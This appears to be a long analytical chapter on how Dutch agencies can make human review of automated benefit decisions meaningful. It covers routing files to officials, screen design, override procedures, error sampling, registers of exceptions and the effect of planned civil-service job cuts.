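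The evidence on AI routing in municipalities is thin. *Techno-Optimism and Its Impact on Repetitive Civil Servant Decision Making* (De Vries, 2024), a master's thesis supervised in part by someone from the software company Councyl, examines The Hague's attempt to introduce it for applications under the Dutch Social Support Act. De Vries identified faster handling, less need for specialist knowledge and better decisions as the main possible benefits. But the case study ended early because the plan did not fit what the municipality needed at the time. She also judged the available safety measures inadequate, and admits that she began by assuming municipalities would benefit greatly from AI. This one abandoned project is no argument against the simple rule above, which needs no AI.

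### Learning to defer

A municipality could also train a model to do the routing. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train a model both to decide files and to pick out the ones it should leave to a person. Older methods made a model abstain whenever its confidence was low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) argued that a model should also take into account the skill of the person who gets the file next.

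Let *m* be the chance that the model is wrong about a certain kind of file, *h* the chance that the official is wrong about it, *L* the harm of a wrong decision and *t* the cost of the official's time. Handing the file over pays when

(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *t*

If a wrong decision does €2,400 of harm and half an hour of an official's time costs €25, the official has to be wrong at least one percentage point less often than the model. With invented error rates, this gives:

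| Kind of file | Model wrong | Official wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, no recent changes | 0.5% | 3% | Model |
| Recent change of address | 10% | 4% | Official |
| Irregular income from self-employment | 20% | 22% | Neither, until someone gets more information |

A router based only on the model's confidence would send the self-employed applicants to an official first, although the official is no better than the model at judging them from the same papers. These applicants should instead be asked for their accounts.

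Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, even when the human decision-maker was inconsistent or prejudiced. They used real data sets but simulated the decision-makers. Real officials learn, get tired and leave, and they may perform differently once the router has changed the mix of cases they handle.

The training data are a bigger obstacle. For each old file, developers need both the official's decision and the right answer. If they treat the official's decision as the right answer, the official will never appear to be wrong, and the router will learn to hand over nearly everything. If they do have the right answers and the model is right in 99 of 100 cases, a router trained to minimise errors may hand over almost nothing, because officials who reverse whatever they doubt add errors. It will also fail to hand over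 refusals where someone needs an exception, because an exception counts as an error in its data.

A municipality should therefore keep the fixed rule that every proposed refusal goes to an official, and use learning to defer, if at all, only to select which proposed grants an official also reviews. With a few thousand applications a year, routing rules that its own staff can write and explain will probably work about as well.

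### Looking for people before the decision

The tenant's file reaches an official because the software proposes a refusal. If officials have seen the same problem in earlier cases, the municipality could already have been looking for tenants in his position.

*Proactief maatwerk* (Goené and Meuwese, 2023), a study for the Dutch interior ministry, examines how agencies practise proactive maatwerk. This means that the agency itself looks for people whom the standard decision fits badly, preferably before it decides, instead of waiting until somebody invokes a hardship clause or objects. The study draws on published material and interviews with 37 people, mostly from large benefit agencies, municipalities and ministries.

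Their best example comes from Tilburg and resembles the tenant's case. The tax authorities kept refusing people rent benefit because they counted the incomes of others who were registered at the same address without the applicants' knowledge. At first the municipality gave the people who asked for help some money from a special budget, which solved the problem only for them. Later the agencies involved created a box that the municipality can tick to tell the tax authorities that nobody else really lives at the address. The benefit then goes through as normal. Tilburg calls this its "maatwerk button", although it mostly corrects errors in the register rather than fixing a problem with the rule.

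In the practice that Goené and Meuwese describe, an official comes across a result that seems wrong, and the agency then checks how many other people have the same problem. If there are many, it can ask the ministry to change the policy. If there are few, it can add the exception to its business rules, which state the conditions for a decision precisely and readably enough for both software and staff to follow. If no form records the circumstance, the agency could find similar cases by using text-analysis software to search letters and case notes.

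Finding people is much harder without such a starting point. Whether a circumstance matters depends on the policy's purpose, which a database does not contain. Goené and Meuwese suggest that policymakers record these purposes in a structured language while drafting the policy, so that developers can later build models around them. This may work for a narrow scheme, but lawmakers often agree on a text without agreeing on its purpose.

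The interviewees thought that the law nearly always leaves room for a solution, and several organisations saw only a handful of cases a year in which a statute itself prevented one. They complained more about practical problems. Officials did not always know that they could report a case that seemed wrong. Finding the right person at another agency depended on a few colleagues' contacts, and data protection law limited what agencies could tell each other. In 2018 the Council of State's advisory division suggested a legal duty to look for similar cases. Some of the organisations said they already did this in part but could do much more.

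Searching everyone's files for signs of illness, divorce or debt also carries a risk, because the agency is going through sensitive information, even if it means well. It is safer to begin with facts that the agency already needs for the decision. For the tenant, the query could be "another adult registered at this address before the applicant's lease began, and not mentioned on the form". A match would put a note on his file, and an official would still have to find out whether he lives alone.

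### Judging the file before seeing the output

If the first thing the official sees is "refuse: household income too high", she will probably read the rest of the file assuming that there is a household. The draft guidance on human intervention from the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) calls this anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first reference point. The authority also gives the example of a recruiter who comes out of an interview doubting that a candidate can lead, and then doubts her own impression because an algorithm has given the candidate a 9.

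The remedy is to have the official record a provisional view before she sees the model's output. She reads the application and the documents, chooses "grant", "refuse" or "cannot tell yet", and names the fact on which her choice depends. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can rely on the machine.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs that delay an AI's advice. The 199 participants replaced an ingredient in meals to lower the carbohydrates, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked for it. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.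 The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, so they may help less with the officials an agency is most worried about.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with AI assistance. Those who first recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found it less useful. They did not take longer, which removes one common objection to the method.

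When a model is right in 99 of 100 cases, it is no improvement if officials agree with it less often regardless of whether it is right. Having officials record a provisional view before they see the model's output is therefore only safe if a disagreement leads to a second look by default. An official who wrote "grant" and then sees "refuse" should not be able to close the file either way until she has checked the fact on which the two differ. This check also makes up for the radiologists' reluctance to consult anyone once they had committed to a view.

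If the routing rule sends only proposed refusals to officials, an official who opens a file already knows what the model recommends. The municipality can put doubtful grants in the same queue and, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests for risk selections, add some random files that the model did not select. The official can still guess the recommendation, but will sometimes be wrong. The municipality should also consider the order of the queue. The authority points out that if officials start at the top of a list sorted alphabetically by place, someone in Amsterdam is more likely to face further investigation than someone in Zoetermeer.

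If it is too much work for officials to decide every case before the algorithm does, an agency can have them do so for several cases as a test, as the authority proposes, and then compare the results. This would at least show whether officials can still decide a case on their own.

### What the screen shows

Once the official has recorded her view, she needs to find out why the model reached a different one. For the tenant, the screen might show this explanation: "Refused. Two adults live at this address. Their joint income is €3,900 a month and the limit is €2,600." The explanation comes from the same register as the refusal, so it repeats the mistake. It also makes the mistake easier to believe, because it is short and clear and the calculation is correct.

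Experiments confirm that explanations can mislead in this way. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People seem to take an explanation as a sign of competence, and checking it takes effort.

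Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much effort it takes to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with the help of an AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A route drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Case files differ from mazes, but an official likewise benefits from an explanation if she can check it faster than she could redo the case.

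For the tenant's file, a more useful screen would show the following:

- **Used:** his salary of €1,500, from last month's payslip; the previous tenant's salary of €2,400, from the tax authorities.
- **Assumed:** that she lives at the address. The register has had her there since 2019, and his lease began in March.
- **Missing:** any statement from him about who lives in the flat.
- **Would change the result:** if he lives alone, he is entitled to €300 a month.

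This gives the official something to check, and each item can link to its source document. It also separates what the municipality knows from what the software filled in, including any averages it put in empty fields.

If the model learned from data, the screen can show how much each fact contributed to the result. In Idaho, a formula set the care budgets of disabled adults. Smuha recounts that when people whose budgets had shrunk went to court, it emerged that the formula lowered a budget by $8,095 for "other neurological impairment" and by $4,201 for needing full help with the laundry. Any caseworker who saw those amounts beside those entries would have known that something was wrong. Such a display helps her notice a reason that makes no sense, but does little to help her notice one that is plausible but false, like the tenant's second income.

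A model may use hundreds of data points, and an official who sees them all will read none of them properly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns against showing a risk score in red, which suggests fraud before anyone has established it, and against showing a bare score of 0.5, because the official can't see where it came from or how it compares with others. It prefers a specific description of the risk to a general number. The municipality has to pay someone to design the screen and test it with the officials who will use it, and the screen will need more work whenever the benefit gets a new condition.

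### Phoning the applicant

The official now knows which fact is in doubt, so she phones the man who knows the answer and asks him who lives in the flat. He says he has never met the previous tenant and still gets her post.

His word is not proof, since a couple who wanted the benefit would tell her the same. The municipality should decide beforehand how much evidence it needs for each amount. For €300 a month, a copy of the lease in one name and a quick check of whether the woman has a job or an address elsewhere may be enough, and a home visit would be disproportionate. The data protection authority's draft adds that people may find a request for more information unpleasant, and that an investigation can itself affect them considerably. It recommends that agencies train officials to recognise when a call is useful and what the alternatives are. An official causes less alarm by asking about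 one specific fact and explaining why she needs it than by asking for three months of bank statements.

The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In 2006, Indiana launched a plan to automate eligibility checks for several welfare programmes. According to Smuha, who draws on research by Virginia Eubanks, the system treated almost any departure from the procedure, even a missed call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, so people lost their benefits. Caseworkers could not easily correct this. A call meant to protect the applicant must not become another reason to refuse him. If he does not pick up, the official can try at another time of day and then write to him. She should draw no conclusion from his silence until he has had a fair chance to reply.

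Then she has to be able to correct the data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives a warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never learned how to change anything. The tenant's official needs a button that removes the second income from this application and makes the software calculate again. If she can only overrule the result, the incorrect household data stay in the file, and the software may stop his benefit at the next monthly check. She should also report the registration to whoever keeps the population register, or the next agency will make the same mistake. Reporting it takes her a few more minutes, and the municipality may never gain from it.

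### Accepting and rejecting

Even then, the official may follow the output because departing from it takes an extra step, such as writing a justification. Smuha's argument for this step is that it can deter officials from breaking the rules or doing favours. This is a fair point, and an agency where officials could grant exceptions to their friends would need some such barrier.

A tool used by the British Home Office is a documented example of unequal effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends what immigration enforcement staff should consider doing next about a person. The Home Office told the data protection regulator, the ICO, that this saves staff from searching for the next suitable case. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) collected the training manuals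 for a complaint to the ICO. It reports that caseworkers have to enter an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

In the part of IPIC that prepares people's removal from the country, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation does not have to write an explanation, according to the manual. She chooses a reason from a menu, which includes "reason not listed", and can add an explanation in a box. Choosing a reason takes seconds, but she also has to update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. She has only 5 days to change her mind about a recommendation she has accepted, compared with 20 days for one she has rejected. She therefore has less time to undo, in the tool, a mistake that could help to remove someone from the country. This seems more serious than the menu, although the menu has attracted more attention.

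The Home Office has an answer to some of this. It told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because somebody still has to enter the action in the main casework system. Accepting therefore takes work too, and without timings nobody can tell which route is longer overall. According to the manual, the menu is meant to help find faults in the rules and the data, which is a sensible purpose. But the Home Office learns about a fault this way only if a caseworker has already noticed it. None of this shows that the extra step changed any particular decision.

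A prefilled form can also influence the decision. If software drafts a complete refusal letter but leaves the official to write a grant from scratch, refusal becomes the easier choice. Prefilling also may not save work. The Home Office had a separate tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS tag. It filled in part of the form on which caseworkers recorded the outcome, but they had to enter some of the data by hand. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient.

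It is better to use the same procedure whether the official follows the output or departs from it. In both cases she names the decisive fact, gets a draft letter and has the same period to change her mind. This keeps the barrier against favours, because she has to account for every decision, and it takes perhaps two minutes per file. Some officials will soon type "agree with system" every time, so the form should ask for a fact from the file rather than an opinion on the output. An exception still needs more explanation than an error correction, because the official has to give its legal basis, but so does a refusal to make an exception the applicant has asked for.

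### Ten thousand applications

Suppose the tenant's municipality receives 10,000 applications for this benefit a year, and the model gets 9,900 of them right. The figures that follow are also invented, but they fit the earlier examples.

The software grants 7,500 standard applications automatically. An official spends 15 minutes on each of another 700 proposed grants that are uncertain or unusual, and half an hour on each of the 1,800 proposed refusals. As before, she doubts 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. When she doubts an output, she spends another half hour checking it, usually by phone, and is then right in 95% of cases.

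| | Applications | Wrong outputs | Second looks | Hours | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grants, automatic | 7,500 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Uncertain or unusual grants | 700 | 20 | 48 | 199 | 8.4 |
| Proposed refusals | 1,800 | 60 | 129 | 965 | 24.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 177 | 1,164 | 52.9 |

The official who read all 10,000 files in the earlier example needed 565 second looks and ended up with 58 wrong decisions. With routing, officials read only a quarter of the files, and 53 wrong decisions remain. Routing leaves fewer errors because reading the standard grants adds more errors than it corrects. The official would doubt 374 correct grants and get about 19 of them wrong after a second look, but would correct only about 13 of the 20 wrong ones. Reading the standard grants would also take 1,875 hours at 15 minutes per file.

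The remaining errors are also less harmful on the whole. If the municipality followed the model in every case, it would wrongly refuse 60 people and wrongly pay 40. With officials involved, it wrongly refuses about 22 and wrongly pays about 31. If a wrongful refusal does €2,400 of harm, officials avoid about €92,000 of harm by preventing 38 of them. At €50 an hour, their time costs about €58,000.

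Making exceptions takes additional time. Suppose that 30 of the correct refusals have an unacceptable result, and that the search for known circumstances and the officials' own questions together find 20 of those people. If each exception takes two hours, because the official has to find a legal basis and consult a colleague, the municipality needs another 40 hours. The other ten people still get a refusal that they should not have had, and the municipality will not know who they are.

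The municipality could phone all 1,671 applicants whose proposed refusal the official did not doubt. This would take about 836 hours and cost some €42,000. It would prevent at most 18 wrongful refusals, worth about €43,000, so it would roughly break even, though it might also turn up some of the ten missing exceptions. Sending a standard message is much cheaper. The municipality can list the facts behind the proposed refusal and ask applicants whether they are right and whether there is anything else it should know. Even if only a third of those 18 people reply, six more will get their benefit. Those who do not reply will probably include some who needed the benefit most, so the official should keep her phone calls for applicants she has reason to think cannot manage a letter.

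All these results depend on her noticing 70% of the wrong refusals. If she notices only 40%, about 39 people will wrongly go without the benefit instead of 22, even with the same software and screens. That could happen if she has ten minutes for a file instead of thirty, or has learned that her manager dislikes phone calls.

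## Time, authority and learning in the organisation

A manager can discourage phone calls without forbidding them. If an official needs permission to depart from an output, or falls behind her colleagues whenever she checks one, she will learn to click "confirm" even if the reject button is right next to it.

### Permission, time and backing

Under Dutch law, an agency can give an official a mandate to decide in its name. The mandate should state which overrides the official may make alone. Correcting a misread payslip should need nobody's consent, because requiring it would make correcting the error slower than accepting the wrong output. For exceptions, an agency might let the official decide alone up to €500, with one colleague's agreement up to €2,500, and after legal advice above that. If an Act reserves the hardship clause for a minister, the official needs to know who acts on the minister's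 behalf and how soon that person must answer.

Requiring a supervisor's approval does not always prevent overrides. Call screeners in Allegheny County needed that approval to close a report labelled "mandatory screen-in", yet they closed about a third of those reports. Much depends on the supervisor, and officials may stop asking after repeated refusals.

Production targets usually count finished files, so a half-hour second look makes an official appear slow. In the municipality with 10,000 applications, the 177 second looks take only about 88 of the officials' 1,164 hours. The municipality can reserve those hours and leave them out of the target. Reading time is harder to protect because it takes up most of the other hours, and nobody can see from a finished file whether the official read it for thirty minutes or ten.

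The official also needs someone to consult. The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial met every weekday morning to discuss new reports, so nobody had to single herself out by asking for help. Dutch benefit agencies have set up maatwerk desks and panels for files that the ordinary process cannot resolve. Panel members should write down their views before they talk because, as De Beer points out, the first speaker influences the rest. The panel should also return the decision to the official who brought the case. Otherwise she may start referring every awkward file to the panel, and applicants would wait longer for answers the official could have given.

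*Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024), a master's thesis on the benefit agencies UWV and SVB, describes two conflicts that such a panel will face. The agencies want to fit solutions to the person but also guarantee equality, and they want to be careful but also efficient. Written reasons help with equality but not with efficiency, and if an agency opens a maatwerk desk without extra staff, people will just wait there instead.

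Some overrides will turn out to be wrong even when the official did everything properly. On the earlier figures, officials in the municipality correct about 53 wrong outputs a year and wrongly override about six right ones. A manager who wants those corrections has to accept some mistaken overrides, and should tell officials so before the first one happens. When one does happen, the manager should ask what the official knew at the time, what she checked and whether she wrote it down. An official who confirmed a wrong output should have to answer the same questions, or following the output will remain the safer choice for her.

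In aviation, EU law forbids airlines and other employers to penalise staff for a mistake that came to light through a safety report, unless the mistake was deliberate or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk. A benefits agency could adopt a similar rule without waiting for legislation. The rule would have to exclude officials who do favours for friends, and their written reasons would help to expose such favours.

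### Who does the second looks after the cuts

The Dutch cabinet wants central government to need far fewer people. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid* (2026), a government announcement of 26 October, sets out savings of €900 million in 2027, rising to €3.5 billion from 2035, and an eventual reduction of about 25,000 full-time jobs. That is roughly 16% of the 160,016 full-time jobs central government had in 2025 (Rijksoverheid, 2026). The police and the armed forces are exempt. The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) reports that ministries, inspectorates and implementing agencies will be most affected, and that some departments could shrink by 45% or even 60%.

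The cabinet will present its targets for saving money with AI in the first quarter of 2027. Monterie (2026) reports in *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* that the plan is for AI applications and chatbots to take over administrative work and contact with citizens on a large scale. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, concedes that AI is no miracle cure. Earlier digital projects often led to more staff, more tasks and higher spending on outside IT workers.

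In EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?*, he argues that digital systems can check a great many tax returns, so fewer people need to work on them. That is reasonable for returns that no selection rule picks out, but those already go through without an official. If the tax administration cuts the staff who check the selected returns, those assessments may count as solely automated, and the selection may lose its legal justification.

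Chatbots raise a similar problem, since a second look is often a phone call. A chatbot could ask the tenant at any hour who lives in his flat, perhaps more patiently than a tired official. Software could also search other registers and add the results to the file, which might cut a second look from thirty minutes to ten. But the tenant's answer helps him only if it reaches somebody with the authority to remove the second income from his application. A chatbot meant to keep callers away from officials will prevent that.

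If an implementing agency with the same workload as the municipality in the earlier example lost 45% of its 1,164 hours, it would have 640 left. If it kept reviewing both the uncertain grants and the proposed refusals, officials would have about 13 minutes for each refusal instead of 30. That is close to the situation in which they notice only 40% of the wrong refusals, and about 39 people would wrongly go without the benefit instead of 22.

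The agency could instead stop reviewing the uncertain grants, which would leave about 19 minutes per refusal. On the earlier figures it would lose almost nothing, because the grant review prevents 13 wrongful payments of €300 but causes nearly two wrongful refusals that do €2,400 of harm each. The review also costs €10,000 in officials' time. The result would be different if a wrongful payment continued for a year before somebody noticed. An agency that has to cut should at least make this calculation, because cutting every task by the same percentage would also reduce the time spent reviewing refusals.

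The cabinet has not yet decided where the job cuts will fall, and it may protect this work. The earlier signs are mixed. In June 2026 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties wrote that agencies still had to work out how many permanent staff they need for the safeguards around risk selection, and it left any funding to later budget decisions. Four months later the cabinet had a figure for the jobs it wanted to cut, but the number needed for the safeguards had still not been settled. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public service, told EenVandaag that implementation has shortages in one place after another, and that starting from an amount of money is the wrong order.

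Van der Burg expects the largest gain to come from simpler policy. In Welingelichte Kringen's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen*, he says the cabinet must propose fewer exceptions in its own bills and must more often say no. Whether this reduces the need for maatwerk depends on how parliament simplifies a rule. If parliament decides that groceries from relatives never count as income, officials have one fewer exception to consider. If it deletes an existing exemption for people who take in a dying relative, the statute becomes shorter, but those people end up turning to an official who may have no power to help them.

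### Measuring whether oversight works

A manager can't tell from the override rate, whether low or high, if the remaining officials notice mistakes. A target would make the rate even less informative, because officials who have to reject at least 2% of outputs will do so whether or not those outputs are wrong. The rate is still useful as an alarm. If officials suddenly reject three times as many outputs about people who have just moved house, somebody should check whether the last software update changed how the system handles addresses.

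To estimate how many decisions are wrong, the agency can draw a random sample of finished cases, including those that no official handled, and have experienced officials decide them again without seeing the model's output or the earlier decision. If they find 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the measured error rate is 1%, but another sample of that size might have contained 6 errors or 15. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 500 to 1,800 wrong decisions out of 100,000.

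| Errors found | Cases decided afresh | Plausible range for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A sample of 100 cases is nearly useless for this purpose, and even 1,000 cases are too few to detect small changes in the error rate. A rise from 10 errors one year to 15 the next may easily be chance. Reviewing 1,000 cases at half an hour each would also take 500 hours, which is too much for a municipality that spends 1,164 hours on the decisions themselves. Several municipalities with the same software could share a sample. They could also draw more cases from the refusals, where a mistake does most harm, and correct for the overrepresentation when they calculate the overall error rate.

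The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they are like the official in the earlier examples, they will doubt about 50 of the 990 right decisions and notice only 7 of the 10 wrong ones. An agency that counted every disagreement as an error would report an error rate of almost 6%, so each disagreement should be checked again. If two people decided each case separately, they would find about 9 of the 10 errors instead of 7, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones.

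The sample contains too few wrong outputs to give a good estimate of how often the original officials notice them. If 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and officials had corrected 7, their true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. To measure it, the agency has to give officials outputs it knows are wrong. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency can attach wrong outputs to closed files with established facts and place these files in the officials' normal queue, while blocking any resulting letters or payments. If officials notice 70 of 100 such outputs, their success rate probably lies between 60% and 79%.

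The test files need to contain the kinds of mistake that occur in practice. An income with a misplaced comma is easy to spot, but a former tenant who is still in the population register looks like an ordinary housemate. The agency should also include files with correct outputs, because otherwise an official who doubts everything will get a perfect score. It should tell officials that there are test files, but not which ones they are. Their scores will somewhat overstate how well they catch errors in normal work, because wrong outputs are more common during the test. For the same reason, continuing to add a few test files may help keep officials alert.

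Test files can also cover exceptions to some extent. A panel could prepare a file like that of the man in hospital, in which the output follows the rule, and agree beforehand that an official should at least raise the question of an exception. The agency would then record whether she raised it and leave open what she should have decided. None of these results should be used in an individual's appraisal, because they are too imprecise. If ten officials share 100 test files, each gets ten, and the range for an official who notices seven is again 35% to 93%.

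Objections and appeals bring in facts that no reviewer could find in the file. For every successful objection, the agency can check whether the decisive fact was already in the file when the official confirmed the output. If it was, the official missed it and may need more time or a better screen. If it wasn't, the agency should find out why nobody asked for it.

### What happens to an override afterwards

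An override helps one person. To help the next one, the official has to record why she made it, and the record has to reach someone who can change something. Four kinds of reason would cover most cases:

| What the official found | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread or miscalculated something | The payslip with €7,950 on it | Developers or supplier |
| A register is wrong | The tenant's predecessor | The body that keeps the register |
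| The form lacks a question | The dying sister, if the law exempts her | Designers of the form |
| The rule has an unacceptable result | The man in hospital, if the rule has no excuse for illness | Policy makers |

The agency should name one person to read these records every week. After, say, three similar corrections in a month, that person would have staff investigate the fault and reopen the files of anyone else it may have affected. The official who reported the fault should hear the outcome. If the software is still misreading the same kind of payslip after a year of her corrections, she will stop reporting the fault, though she may keep correcting it.

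An organisation whose model learns from past cases can reasonably add confirmed error corrections to the training data, after removing the six mistaken overrides a year. Adding exceptions is a bad idea. The model has no field for hospital admissions, so when two late applications have different outcomes, it can only fit the difference using the fields it does have. If the people who got an exception happened to be older, or to live in the neighbourhood around the hospital, the model could learn to excuse lateness based on age or neighbourhood.

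Staff have to report repeated exceptions to people who can change the rule. If the rule is the agency's own policy, the agency can change it within weeks. If it is in an Act, the agency can send the ministry a proposal with the number of people affected, the cost of sparing them, and a possible wording for a general provision. "Eight of our twenty exceptions last year concerned people who were in hospital at the deadline" is more useful to a legislator than a request for more room for maatwerk. The cabinet's plans offer an opening for such proposals, because Rijksoverheid announces a yearly act to simplify legislation and a goal of scrapping or simplifying at least 500 rules a year. The cabinet also wants far fewer policy evaluations than the present 400 or so a year, which would make ministries more reliant on agencies' reports to learn that a rule works out badly.

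### A register of exceptions

Most exceptions will not become general rules soon, and some never will. Until then, an agency can keep treatment equal by recording each exception where the next official will find it. For the man in hospital, the entry could look like this:

- **Rule:** applications after the deadline fail.
- **Deciding fact:** the applicant was in hospital until the day of the deadline and applied nine days after going home.
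- **Reason:** the deadline exists to make people apply promptly, and he could not.
- **Legal basis:** the provision that allowed the departure.
- **Evidence:** a letter from the hospital.
- **Extent:** full acceptance, with payment from the normal date.

Before deciding on an exception, an official searches for earlier cases with the same deciding fact. She can depart from them, but has to write down what is different. An applicant who left hospital three months before applying would probably not get the same result, and the official would explain why in a note for the colleague who gets the next such case.

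The register must include requests that officials rejected. If it lists only successful ones, nobody can see that one team accepts hospital letters and another doesn't, or whether people who write well get exceptions more often than people with the same facts who write badly. Once a year, someone outside the team should compare accepted and rejected requests with similar facts, and reopen rejected ones where the difference in outcome has no good explanation.

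If a municipality makes twenty exceptions a year, a new official can read its register in an afternoon. A large agency needs search software and someone to keep the descriptions consistent, because "in hospital", "admitted" and "recovering from surgery" might otherwise look like different grounds. Rare circumstances can identify a person even without a name, so an agency could keep the individual entries internal and publish short summaries of the common grounds, which would show legal aid workers what to ask for. Publication will tempt a few people to invent a matching story, which is one reason to record the evidence as well.

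Officials can come to apply the register too rigidly. After five hospital cases, an official may refuse someone who cared for a dying husband at home because no entry mentions carers. The entries should help officials explain a decision to the next applicant. The work instruction should include a rule that a missing entry is not evidence against an applicant.

### Who shapes the system

These reports are of little value if the people who design the system don't use them. Nouws (2026) studies those people in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology. He uses "Algorithmic Kafka" to describe the situation of citizens who are trapped in a digital bureaucracy and don't know how to get out. He traces part of the problem to the design process, and thinks public servants underestimate their influence on it because they don't see themselves as designers.

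Nouws proposes that an agency make one group responsible for the whole system, including the procedures and people around the software, and have that group exchange written proposals with elected politicians. He tried this in a simulation where a few city councillors and municipal public servants designed a system for paying an allowance. The councillors wrote down four goals and four constraints. They put the *menselijke maat*, the human dimension, above the purpose of the system, which puzzled the public servants. The designers then sketched two versions, one that paid people automatically and one that required them to apply, and recommended a combination.

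While drawing the system together, the group discovered a misunderstanding. The policy maker seemed to think that people would check all the applications by hand, and his technical colleagues needed some time to explain that with so many applications only automated checks were feasible. If nobody had noticed, he might have written a policy that relied on the judgement of officials who would never see the files.

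The designers also checked whether their planned system could treat citizens arbitrarily, and concluded that it could not. They trusted the objection procedure to catch any mistakes. But they had included it mostly because the law requires one, and did not work out what it would look like or how automated decisions would affect it. Nouws thinks such procedures need much more detail. The councillors asked for more ways for citizens to contact the municipality, but the designers thought this would be too inefficient.

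The exercise was small, and Nouws notes that its outcome had no real consequences, so the participants had little reason to be careful. Still, real designers could plausibly share their confidence in objections, which is misplaced if many people with a good case never object. An agency could counter this by asking an official who handles files to attend the design meetings and bring last year's overrides and register of exceptions. The designers would then have to say where in their drawing the tenant or the man in hospital gets a different answer.

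The Dutch government has tried to guide designers with a national algorithm framework (*Algoritmekader*), which sets out the requirements for algorithms in public bodies, and a public algorithm register. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties has added the data protection authority's conditions for risk selection to the framework, including the one on meaningful human intervention. The framework helps only if people read it, and when the central government's audit service examined eight national bodies, including the tax administration and UWV, six had hardly known it beforehand, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. It also focuses on AI and pays less attention to other algorithms, such as those for automated risk selection.

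Only three of the eight could largely show that their algorithm complied with the GDPR, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. This weakness had already appeared in a 2024 survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which Tweakers' *Rekenkamer* summarises. Public bodies did not know whether 35% of their 120 AI systems met expectations, in some cases because nobody had defined the purpose in advance. An agency that has not defined a system's purpose can't review the sample of 1,000 cases, because its reviewers would not know what to count as an error.

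The audit service also checked 37 entries from ten bodies in the algorithm register. Gemeente.nu reports that the administrative fields were nearly always in order. The field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros, and the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Half of the bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought. This matters particularly for municipalities, which buy much of their software and may have to ask the supplier before correcting anything.

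The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has observed that smaller organisations lag behind because they lack the capacity to control the AI they use. It wants to make algorithm registration compulsory and, according to Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector*, expects this to increase the number of entries and improve their quality. The number would surely rise, but the audit findings give less reason for confidence about quality, since the bodies that had registered voluntarily still left out the drawbacks.

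The auditors suggest a decision tree that shows an agency which requirements apply to its type of algorithm. They also found one organisation that records responsibilities for each algorithm, which takes more work than a general policy but brings accountability closer to the algorithm's users. Such a record could also name the officials who may override the output, the developer who must respond when they report a fault, and the policy maker who receives the exceptions.
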